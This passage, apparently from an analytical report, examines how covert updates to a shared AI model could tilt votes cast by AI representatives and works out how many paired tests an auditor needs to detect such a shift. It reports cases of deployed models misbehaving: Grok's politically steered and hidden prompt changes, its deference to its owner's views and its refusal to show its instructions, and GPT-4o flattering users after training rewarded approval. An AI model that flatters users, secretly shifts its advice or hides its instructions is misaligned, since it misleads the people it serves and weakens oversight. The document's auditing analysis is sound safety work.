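Existing conflict-of-interest rules are also written for conflicts that lie with people. Under JPMorgan's guidelines, a vote may be compromised if it affects an important supplier, and one remedy is to keep the conflicted staff away from the vote. But if the supplier had provided the model behind Proxy IQ, removing staff would leave the supplier's own product advising on the vote. Handing the decision to an independent service, another remedy in the guidelines, would work better, provided the service did not use the same model.

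### How much published votes reveal

Defenders of AI advice can fairly reply that human advisers were also concentrated and opaque. Hall cites research suggesting that an ISS recommendation might swing a vote by 20 percentage points. In August 2026, the US Justice Department raised concerns about concentration among proxy advisers and withdrew a 1987 letter saying it would not take enforcement action against ISS, according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*. If every manager wrote its own instructions for its own AI, no single adviser could sway all their votes, but this benefit would shrink if they all used one provider's model.

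The human advisers at least published their policies. For 2026, ISS stopped generally supporting shareholder proposals on subjects such as climate change and diversity, and began judging them case by case. This change could affect many votes, but anyone could read about it beforehand. Braswell and colleagues could even report that BlackRock had replaced "we may vote against" with "we may not support" in its guidelines. Hall's experiment suggests that edits this small can matter in a prompt, where outsiders would not see them.

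Votes also leave a public record, which is an advantage over private advice. Wokaty (2026), in *The Accountability Gap*, lists mutual funds and most exchange-traded funds among those that must report their votes in full. The form is annual, so a vote early in the reporting year can take about a year to appear there. Researchers use such records. Stewart (2026), for example, compared the votes of 50 large US managers over three years in *US Proxy-Voting Trends*.

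This kind of comparison could reveal a broad change in a manager's behaviour, but the cause would be hard to identify. JPMorgan opposed 15% of the 10,679 management pay proposals it voted on in 2025. If that fell to 12%, companies might have proposed better plans, or the portfolio managers might have changed their views. Market-wide results from the 2026 season are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that average support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9% while the number submitted fell from 951 to 789. Investors may have become more sympathetic, or the weakest proposals may no longer have been submitted.

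A narrow covert shift would be even harder to find. In 2025, an activist investor sought four seats on the board of the energy company Phillips 66. JPMorgan supported two of the activist's candidates, and one of them won a seat. A beneficiary who cared about just that contest would have to influence the advice only once, and no statistical study of past votes would detect it. Even if an investigator found out later, the directors would already be in place.

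Running the old and new versions of the AI on the same proxy statements would be a much better check, because only the AI would differ. The number of proposals needed would depend on the size of the shift. JPMorgan could do this whenever it changes Proxy IQ, but an outsider would need access to both versions.

More detailed voting records would also help. Kentucky TRS, the state's pension fund for teachers, lists each vote in its *TRS Quarterly Proxy Voting Report* (2026) alongside the recommendations of the fund's adviser and the company's management. If JPMorgan published Proxy IQ's recommendation and version number next to each vote, outsiders could see how often portfolio managers overruled it and whether its advice changed after an update.

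## A calculated vote: how small a shift matters and how many tests reveal it

The number of tests an auditor needs to catch a covert shift depends mostly on the size of the shift, and in a close vote a very small shift can change the result. In this section's invented example, a region puts a housing measure to a million residents. Each resident has an AI representative, and all the representatives run on one model. If every representative voted exactly as its person wanted, 495,000 would vote yes and 505,000 no, and the measure would fail by one percentage point.

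### Independent errors and a shared shift

Suppose each representative has a 5% chance of getting its person's vote wrong, independently of the others. The 495,000 people who want a yes would produce 470,250 yes votes (95%), and the 505,000 who want a no would produce another 25,250 by mistake (5%). The expected result is therefore 495,500 yes votes to 504,500 no votes.

Chance would move that total only slightly. Its standard deviation, which measures how far a random total typically strays from its average, is √(1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 218 votes. Yes would need about 4,500 more votes to win, which is over 20 standard deviations, so the outcome stands. The outcome would almost certainly be the same even if the representatives got one vote in four wrong, roughly the error rate of the Brazilian digital twins. The expected yes vote would then be 497,500 and the standard deviation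 about 433, leaving yes almost six standard deviations short.

Now suppose that one update moves 5,001 representatives from no to yes and none the other way. With no other errors, the measure passes by 500,001 to 499,999. The random errors affected about 50,000 votes, ten times as many as the update, but nearly cancelled out because they went in both directions.

A single wrong vote would again reveal very little, because a resident who wanted to vote no would have about a 1% chance of being among the 5,001 and a 5% chance of being affected by an ordinary mistake.

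### Copies of one model tend to err together

The assumption of independence is probably false for representatives that share a model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. The copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.70, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together.

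The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation. Ten copies count as about 1.4 independent forecasters. The formula levels off at 1/ρ, so a million copies would also count as about 1.4. Accuracy stayed flat as the number of agents rose from 5 to 40. Mixing different models lowered the correlation to about 0.40, which is still far from independence.

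Part of the cause was preference optimisation, a kind of post-training that teaches a model which of two answers raters prefer. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Providers use this training to make models more helpful, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

Researchers call this dependence on one model algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent judgments would. A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) goes too far for such models when it describes a shared model's errors as perfectly correlated.

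The measured correlation also depends on how independence is defined. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Representatives also read different notes about different people, so their errors should be less alike than those of ten agents answering the same question.

However, if errors in the invented vote tended to push votes the same way, with a correlation of just 0.0004, the standard deviation would rise from 218 votes to about 4,400. Honest mistakes would then pass the measure about 15% of the time, assuming the totals follow a bell curve. So a surprising result in a close vote is weak evidence of tampering, and a beneficiary could plausibly call it an accident.

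### What a voting rule can absorb

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024; final version in EPJ Data Science, 2026) simulated 363 elections by giving language models the traits of real voters. In the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, the models matched 84.5% of individual choices on average.

The remaining errors did not cancel out. In 2016, one candidate led by 4.0 percentage points among the sampled humans, 8.8 points among GPT-4o mini's simulated voters and 14.4 points among GPT-3.5's. Independent errors would have shrunk that lead, as they did in the invented vote. The lead also grew in 2012, though it shrank in 2020. All three leads were wide enough that these errors changed none of the winners in the sample, but errors of the size seen in 2016 would easily have flipped the housing vote.

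The errors resemble a covert shift in that they moved many votes in the same direction. But nobody chose that direction or aimed the errors at a particular issue, and Majumdar and colleagues did not test a deliberate shift.

The study's more hopeful finding concerns participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. In 2023, the Swiss town of Aarau let residents divide 50,000 francs among 33 proposed projects. The models reproduced individual ballots very poorly, matching only about 6% of people's preferences between pairs of projects. They reproduced the list of winners much better under two proportional rules, equal shares and Phragmén's rule, with agreement averaging 69.9% across the real vote and a survey with five hypothetical projects. Agreement was substantially lower under the "utilitarian greedy" rule, which funds the most popular projects until the money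 runs out.

Equal shares divides the budget equally among voters, and each voter's share can go only to projects that voter supports. With 1,703 voters in Aarau, each controlled about 29 francs. The cheapest project cost 500 francs and needed at least 18 supporters, while one costing 24,000 needed at least 818. Majumdar and colleagues think the rule is stable because cheap projects need so little support that they tend to win regardless of who votes. The rule also produces more winners, which makes agreement easier, but it still had an advantage when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

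This stability might not hold under a targeted shift. Equal shares would limit how much money a beneficiary could capture, since moving 0.5% of voters redirects at most about 0.5% of the budget. But a few votes could decide whether a cheap project close to the threshold is funded. And no proportional rule can help with a yes-or-no measure, because the region either approves the housing or doesn't.

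### Testing the old and new versions separately

Suppose an auditor suspects that the update changed votes on housing. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a half-point shift. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes 80% as a common minimum for that chance.

The simplest approach is to ask the old version n questions and the new version n different ones. Each question contains notes about a resident and the text of the measure. If p is the share of yes votes, each version's result has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. These variances add, so the difference between the two results has a variance of 2p(1 − p)/n and a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n).

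A difference counts as significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true shift, δ, must be another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives:

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

With p at 0.5 and δ at 0.005, the auditor needs 156,800 answers from each version. Select Statistics' online calculator uses almost the same formula.

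The number is so large because δ is squared. According to a table in MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, distinguishing 50% from 40% takes 389 answers per group. That difference is 20 times the half-point shift, so detecting it takes about 1/400 as many answers.

If the auditor knew exactly how often the old version voted yes, 78,400 answers from the new one would be enough. NIST's *Sample sizes required* covers this kind of comparison with a fixed value. But learning the old rate that precisely would take an even larger earlier test.

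### Asking both versions the same questions

The auditor can do far better by giving both versions the same notes and the same measure. The versions will usually agree, and only their disagreements help reveal a shift. McNemar's test is the standard method for this comparison.

Score each pair of answers as +1 if only the new version votes yes, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 if they agree. If d is the share of pairs that differ, the variance of this score is almost exactly d. The same reasoning as before then gives:

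n = d(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Suppose 5% of pairs differ by chance, half in each direction. The shift adds another 0.5%, so d is 5.5% and the auditor needs about 17,250 pairs. Among them, about 431 votes would switch to no and 517 to yes. The difference of 86 is 2.8 times its standard deviation of 31, as the formula requires.

This takes about one-ninth as many questions as separate samples. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found a median reduction factor of only 2.15 across 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. Two versions of one model should agree more often than two unrelated models, so a larger reduction is plausible, but the ninefold figure depends on the assumption that 5% of pairs differ by chance. If 20% did, the auditor would need about 64,300 questions.

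Half-point differences are hard to establish in practice too. Kotawala describes two models that scored 0.46 percentage points apart on a test of 10,042 questions, a gap that was statistically significant by one standard method but not by another. A common shortcut with sample-size calculators can also give half the correct number of pairs. An auditor who made that mistake would miss the half-point shift about half the time.

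Outside auditors may struggle to write 17,250 realistic sets of notes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends asking each question several times and averaging the answers. If the chance disagreements come entirely from randomness in the model's answers, asking each question ten times per version would cut the number of questions to about 3,100. The total number of answers would rise from 34,500 to about 63,000, but extra answers are usually easier to get than good questions.

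Lightly reworded copies of the same notes are a poor substitute for new ones. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error. An auditor would need about nine times as many questions to offset that.

The auditor might do better to concentrate on people whose notes point both ways, like Joan's, since their representatives are probably the easiest to move. Suppose 50,000 of the million representatives are like this and vote more or less at random, and the whole shift falls on them. Moving 5,000 of them is a ten-point shift within the group, which about 390 pairs would reveal. The auditor could find them by asking the old version the same question several times and seeing where its answer varies.

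### Why old versions are worth keeping

Paired testing works best if the old version can still run. Once a provider deletes it, an auditor can compare the new version only with answers saved earlier. A stored version can answer new questions, including ones about issues nobody suspected at the time of the update. The provider would have to keep the old system prompt, routing rules and tools as well as the weights.

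With all of that and the residents' notes, the operator could rerun the entire vote. The new version would produce a surplus of about 5,000 switches to yes, more than 20 times the standard deviation expected from chance alone.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for auditors who have only black-box access to both versions. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money, bets on each new batch of answers that the versions behave differently, and reports a change if the money grows twentyfold. If the versions behave the same, this happens at most 5% of the time, however long the auditor keeps going. The auditor can therefore stop once the evidence is strong enough, without choosing a sample size beforehand.

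Richter and colleagues tried the test on models whose safety training they had removed. Hundreds of prompts were often enough to detect the increase in toxic language, and within 2,000 prompts the test caught almost 80% of even the least altered models. That is encouraging for detecting large changes in general behaviour, but a half-point shift on one issue would take far more prompts to find.

### When nobody knows which issue to test

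So far we have assumed that the auditor knows to test housing. If a beneficiary might care about any of 200 issues, testing each at the 5% level would produce about ten false alarms even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 200, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5% or less. The measured shift on an issue must then exceed about 3.66 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to count as a detection, so the auditor needs about 44,500 pairs per issue.

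The correction makes each test only 2.6 times as large. Most of the extra cost comes from running the test on all 200 issues, which takes 8.9 million pairs in total. At an assumed one cent per answer, testing housing alone would cost about $345, and testing all 200 issues would cost about $178,000. A large provider could easily afford that after a major update, but a residents' group probably couldn't.

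Testing in two rounds would reduce the number of pairs needed. The auditor could screen all 200 issues on the list at the 5% level, then retest the ten or so suspicious ones with new questions. This would take roughly 5 million pairs, with the same overall chances of a false alarm and a detection. A bigger weakness is that both rounds would miss a shift on any issue not on the list.

### Behaviour that rarely appears

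A shift might also appear only in certain contexts. If a behaviour occurs in one context in 10,000, the chance of missing it in n random tests is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. The auditor needs about 30,000 tests to reduce that chance to 5%.

Seeing the behaviour once would not be enough to recognise it, because at the usual 5% error rate the same tests would also contain about 1,500 ordinary mistakes. The behaviour could do harm even if it is rare. Conversations about a single local vote could easily be one in 10,000 of a provider's total, so behaviour that rare could still affect every representative in that vote.

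Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They ask each test query many times to estimate its small probability of producing a bad answer, then extrapolate from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk.

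This is an improvement for accidental failures, whose risk often rises gradually from one query to another. It may not work for a deliberate shift confined to one context, since queries outside that context might give no warning. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports that rewording a query can change the probability of a harmful answer even when the meaning stays the same. An auditor should therefore try several wordings of a ballot measure, though these don't count as independent questions.

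### Wide margins, several providers and honest changes

Most votes are decided by more than one percentage point. When the margin is wider, a beneficiary has to sway more representatives, which makes the shift much easier to detect. The table keeps the assumption that 5% of paired answers differ by chance.

| Result without a shift (yes to no) | Representatives that must switch | Answers needed from each version, separate samples | Pairs needed, same questions |
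|---|---|---|---|
| 495,000 to 505,000 | 5,001 | 156,800 | 17,250 |
| 480,000 to 520,000 | 20,001 | 9,800 | 1,370 |
| 400,000 to 600,000 | 100,001 | 390 | 120 |

Using several providers has a similar effect, as does having many residents vote for themselves. If the provider behind the update ran only 200,000 of the million representatives, it would have to move 2.5% of its own, and about 940 pairs would reveal the shift. But market shares can be misleading. Several services may use one provider's model under different names, and a provider that is small nationally may serve most of one town. Separate models may also share some faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses evidence that models built from the same components are more likely to give correlated outputs.

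Honest changes are harder to rule out. Running both versions on the same notes rules out a change in public opinion, but it doesn't show why the new version votes differently.

An update that only reduced random mistakes would have little effect on the total. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 2% would lower the expected yes vote by only 300, from 495,500 to 495,200. But if the old version had wrongly turned thousands of yes votes into noes, an honest correction could produce the same half-point shift as a covert change. To tell which had happened, the auditor would have to ask some of the residents whose representatives switched how they had wanted to vote.

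## Grok, whose political answers changed with its updates

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-documented case of a deployed model whose political answers changed with its updates. Users of X, the social network Musk also owns, can tag Grok under a post to ask whether the post is true. Grok often answers in public, in under 450 characters, according to PolitiFact. It is not an AI representative, because it doesn't vote or speak for anyone, but it depends on the same layers as Joan's representative. Four episodes in 2025 involved changes or faults in those layers.

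### Two prompt changes that xAI disowned

In February 2025, an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of Grok 3's internal instructions, or system prompt. VentureBeat reported that one line told the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that an employee had added it without asking anyone. According to Fortune (2025), he said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. It is unclear how long the line had been there before Walls found it.

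Removing the line did not bring back the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects fine-tuning or some other control on xAI's servers. Different search results or ordinary variation between answers could also explain the change. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for xAI to disclose such controls as well.

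At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. Users who asked about a baseball player's salary or a wrestling match then received replies about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the replies that day. They continued for several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. On May 16, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

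If xAI's account is right, somebody wanted Grok to give a particular answer about South Africa, but they are unlikely to have wanted it in replies about baseball. This side effect exposed the change quickly. On May 15, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. According to The Decoder, this may have been another side effect, since the altered prompt reportedly told the bot to distrust mainstream accounts. The motive remains unknown. Musk had often promoted similar claims about South Africa, but that doesn't show that he ordered the change or knew about it.

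Asking Grok did not help, because some of its replies described an instruction to treat the genocide as real, while its reply to CNBC denied any such programming. X also appears to have deleted many of the posts, so outsiders had to rely on screenshots and press reports.

### The July prompt and the extremist posts

In June 2025, a user complained that Grok was too progressive because it had called right-wing violence in America deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk accused the bot of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By July 6, its system prompt included an instruction to give "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Users soon noticed its answers shifting to the right. Fortune (2025) reported that one answer called electing more Democrats "detrimental". The bot also praised Adolf Hitler and called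 itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction on July 8, about two days after it appeared, and temporarily took the bot offline.

Musk had openly asked for less progressive answers, so part of this change was intentional. Nothing suggests that anyone at xAI wanted praise for Hitler. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that models don't precisely understand their system prompts, and that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content. Editing a system prompt is therefore an easy but imprecise way to change a model's answers.

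The exact cause is still uncertain. xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about being "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line does not appear in the prompt history xAI had published, so anyone studying that history would have missed one of the instructions xAI held responsible.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

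In July 2025, users of the new Grok 4 saw in its search logs that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering a political question. This behaviour did not begin with a prompt change. The developer Jeremy Howard and others reproduced it in fresh chats, according to *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions*.

The news agency AFP asked Grok whom it supported for mayor of New York. Grok checked the polls and then Musk's posts, and said that candidate Zohran Mamdani's proposed $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision". In most of AFP's tests, which SpaceDaily published, Grok did not cite Musk. The Decoder likewise found that Grok searched for Musk's views on abortion but not on the best type of mango.

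Grok 4's official system prompt did not tell it to look up what xAI or Musk had said. For contentious topics, it told Grok to use sources representing all sides. xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), was that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own as an AI, but looked for the company's or Musk's statements because xAI had made it. Around July 15, xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its "independent analysis" instead. The behaviour probably came from the weights, though outsiders couldn't rule out a hidden instruction. It operated through the search tool, and xAI addressed it in the system prompt.

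If xAI's account is right, nobody deliberately gave Grok this habit, so it was not a secret loyalty. The effect on a represented person could be just as bad. If Joan had mixed feelings about the flats, a representative with this habit might settle them by checking the provider's owner's opinion of the flats.

### The New York Times analysis

In September 2025, the New York Times published an attempt to measure how Grok's politics had changed. Its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They put these to Grok through its API, the interface programmers use, with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. This recreated older versions of the bot, at least in their prompts.

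One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics", but with the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By July 11, answers to more than half the questions had moved right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage FlowingData quotes.

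These counts are weaker evidence of a general move to the right than they may seem. If 21 answers moved right (the smallest majority of 41) and 14 moved left, the split could easily be due to chance. A split at least as uneven would occur about 31% of the time if each of those 35 answers were equally likely to move either way. The split by subject is more informative. It also shows why a single score for political slant is a poor test, since moves to the right on taxes and to the left on abortion could cancel out in the average.

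Grok's answers on discrimination also moved left, which xAI presumably did not intend, since Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke". The Decoder attributes the public Grok's slant to deliberate editorial choices. That is a fair description of the instruction to be politically incorrect, but it doesn't follow that xAI chose each answer that changed.

Some of the changes lasted only days. An update just after the Hitler posts moved the answers clearly to the left, and a later one reversed this, according to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*. On July 11, new instructions told Grok not to "blindly trust" the mainstream media. Its answer to how many genders there are changed from "potentially infinite" on July 8 to two by July 11. If a town's AI representatives had run on the public version of Grok, a vote on July 9 might have gone differently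 from one on July 11.

The method changes one layer at a time, so if the weights and the questions stay the same, a consistent difference between two versions must come from the prompt. The Times also tested a business version of Grok that ran without xAI's editorial instructions. It gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini, which supports the view that the prompts caused much of the slant.

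The same design cannot detect a change in the weights. xAI retrained Grok between May and July, so its answers on X may have changed more or less than the reconstruction suggests. The reconstruction also cannot include instructions that xAI never published, such as the missing line from July. The bot on X also searched for current posts and news, which nobody could fully recreate weeks later.

Questioning the live system at regular intervals would avoid some of these problems. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, partly to see how answers changed across updates. Such a survey can detect a change in any layer, but it can't show which layer was responsible, and it has to start before the update. The two methods work best together, because the survey can find a change and the reconstruction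 can test whether the prompt explains it.

### What became of xAI's remedies

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers 24 hours a day.

Publishing the prompts was the most useful of these measures because it let outsiders compare versions, as the Times did, instead of guessing why Grok gave an odd reply. For a while xAI was also more open than most of its rivals. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) covered eight AI companies and found that only xAI and Anthropic published the system prompts of their leading models. Unlike Anthropic's, xAI's collection also included the text it added to API requests.

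But someone at xAI had to update the collection by hand. Willison blamed this process for the line missing in July and recommended that new prompts appear on GitHub automatically when they go into use. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page, which now uses the name SpaceXAI, showed that the company had last updated the prompts on November 18, 2025. It had updated several of its other projects in August or September. xAI may not have changed any prompts in those ten months, but that would be surprising for a company that had rewritten Grok's instructions several times in a single month. In April 2026, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) described Anthropic as the only major lab that published the prompts of its chat products.

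Even with a complete collection, readers would have to trust the company that these were the prompts in use. Asking the model to display its prompt is not a reliable check. In July 2025, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, then available only on a $300-a-month plan, refused to show its instructions. Willison later added that a display fault might explain the refusal, and that prompt text another user had extracted might have come from a web search.

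Reviewing employees' changes addresses the problem xAI described in February and May. xAI already had a review process in May, but whoever made the change bypassed it, so tightening the process made sense. The July prompt, however, looks like company policy, so reviewers of employees' changes would probably have approved it. Musk had publicly promised a change in that direction, and on July 15, a week after removing the directive, xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

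Round-the-clock monitoring may have helped xAI respond to the Hitler posts, though the directive had by then been in the prompt for about two days. A monitoring team can recognise an outrageous reply, but it would have no reason to flag a polite answer about taxes that was slightly to the right of the previous week's, because the answer would look fine on its own. Someone would have to compare the versions to notice the shift, and xAI did not promise to do that.

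### Election recommendations in 2025 and 2026

On November 4, 2025, as Virginia and New Jersey voted, X users posted screenshots of Grok recommending Democrats when given sample ballots. A writer for the conservative site PJ Media (2025) tried to reproduce this result but got no specific recommendation for Virginia or New York.

A year later, a much larger test found a strong preference for the other party. On October 21, 2026, the research group Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress or governor. The researchers required a single name and gave no information about the voter. Both models could search the web, and each answered three times per race. The counts below come from *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that analyzed Convovo's published data.

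| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Other | 24 | 13 |
| Refused | 375 | 313 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

The headline of IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) overstates the result, because the 92% leaves out refusals and answers naming other candidates. Grok named a Republican in 66% of all its answers, and GPT named a Democrat in 75%. The Grok and ChatGPT apps refused to answer the same question, and OpenAI said the test did not reflect how people normally use ChatGPT.

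The evidence doesn't show that Grok's political answers reversed between the two Novembers. The 2025 reports were screenshots from an earlier version of Grok, with different ballots and wording. Convovo tested each model at one point in time, so it measured a slant and not the effect of an update.

In Convovo's second test, which turned search off for 30 races, GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times, while Grok refused in 27 races and chose a Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's choice comes largely from its weights, while Grok's depends mainly on its searches and sources, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). Missing candidate names don't fully explain Grok's refusals, because it refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races when the researchers supplied names and parties but no search.

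With search on, Grok's answers drew on a conservative Christian voter guide 39% of the time and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, 23% of the time. A change to the search tool or to those websites could therefore alter its recommendations without any change to the weights or system prompt, so someone reading the published prompts would not see it.

The study doesn't show that either company intended its model's slant. According to Begeek, Musk has given more than $445 million to support Republican candidates, so he could have had a motive. But GPT's preference was even more one-sided, so a motive and a slant together are weak evidence that the slant was intended.

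The researchers also noticed that each request to Grok carried about 1,240 more tokens (units of text, often shorter than a word) than they had written. They could not read or remove this text. It may only explain how to use the search tool. xAI had published the text it added to API requests in 2025, but that collection was last updated in November of that year, so the researchers could not use it to determine what the model was receiving eleven months later.

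### Changes that nobody would notice

People found the four problems of 2025 because they were easy to see. Users could read the February instruction and Grok 4's searches, and the public replies in May and July were absurd or offensive. A covert shift of half a point on one housing measure would have none of these features. We therefore can't infer from the known incidents how many subtle changes, if any, there have been at xAI or anywhere else.

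Subtler cases are also harder to interpret. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, asked Grok whether climate change was an urgent threat. The answer included findings by American government scientists, followed by talking points used by people who deny the problem, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*. Dessler had the expertise to see what was wrong with the answer, but most users would have thought it was balanced. Even an expert could not tell from the answer whether someone had asked for the change.

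Grok's history also gives some reason to doubt that models are easy to steer. Musk wanted less progressive answers and ran the company that wrote the prompts, yet about a third of the tested answers moved the other way. Platformer noted in May 2025 that Grok often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues. But the attempts to steer Grok were aimed at its general outlook and mostly used short instructions, so they don't show how well fine-tuning on a single issue would work.

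Grok's users also had an advantage that Joan lacks, because thousands of them could ask the bot the same question, compare its replies and post the strange ones.

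## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update and proposals for guarding the pipeline

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that caused GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to flatter users. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for that day mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". By April 29 the company had withdrawn the update. Its two published accounts of the failure describe its internal checks in more detail than xAI's explanations of the changes to Grok did.

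### How training came to reward flattery

In reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training, the model writes answers to prompts and the company scores them with several reward signals. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

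An invented example shows how that can happen. An honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If w is the weight on user ratings and 1 − w is the weight on the primary signal, the honest answer totals 8 − 3w and the flattering one 6 + 3w, so training favours flattery once w exceeds one third. If w started at zero, three changes that each added 0.15 would look harmless one at a time, but together they would raise it to 0.45. OpenAI's accounts give no weights, but the company tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and each change in this update had looked beneficial on its own.

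Besides complimenting users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. An AI representative trained this way might agree with whatever Joan said last, so her complaint about the gardens on the morning of the vote could outweigh her months of worry about rent.

### The checks it passed

OpenAI tested the combined model before release, and it did well on standard tests of mathematics, coding and chat. The safety tests dealt mostly with harm that malicious users might cause. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with other people's, and those users seemed to like the model. No release test measured the model's flattery, usually called sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

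Some of the experts who tested the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good test results and happy users, and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the fault because it measured users' approval, as did the training signal that had helped cause the fault. Such a test would be no better at detecting a covert shift. Joan might give her representative a thumbs-up for explaining the housing measure in a clear and friendly way, without knowing that an update had changed its vote.

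Early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear by Sunday, April 27. Late that night, staff edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt edit was a sensible emergency measure, but it also shows that a few people at a provider can change how a model treats hundreds of millions of users within hours, a speed that would be just as useful to a beneficiary of covert influence.

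The episode was an accident, so we should be careful about what else we infer from it. Nobody had designed the flattery to pass OpenAI's tests, the testers could voice their doubts freely, and the change affected so many conversations that users noticed it within days. Checks that missed such a conspicuous change would probably also miss a small, concealed one. But the main fault was the lack of a test for flattery, so the episode doesn't show that a company would miss a shift on housing if it compared the old and new versions on that topic.

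### How OpenAI's release checks have changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates and said it would explain the known limitations of even small updates.

OpenAI soon tested its models for sycophancy, and *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the results from the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The score, where lower is better, fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early live tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paying users. However, *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises the worry that training against obvious flattery will teach models a subtler kind that users don't recognise.

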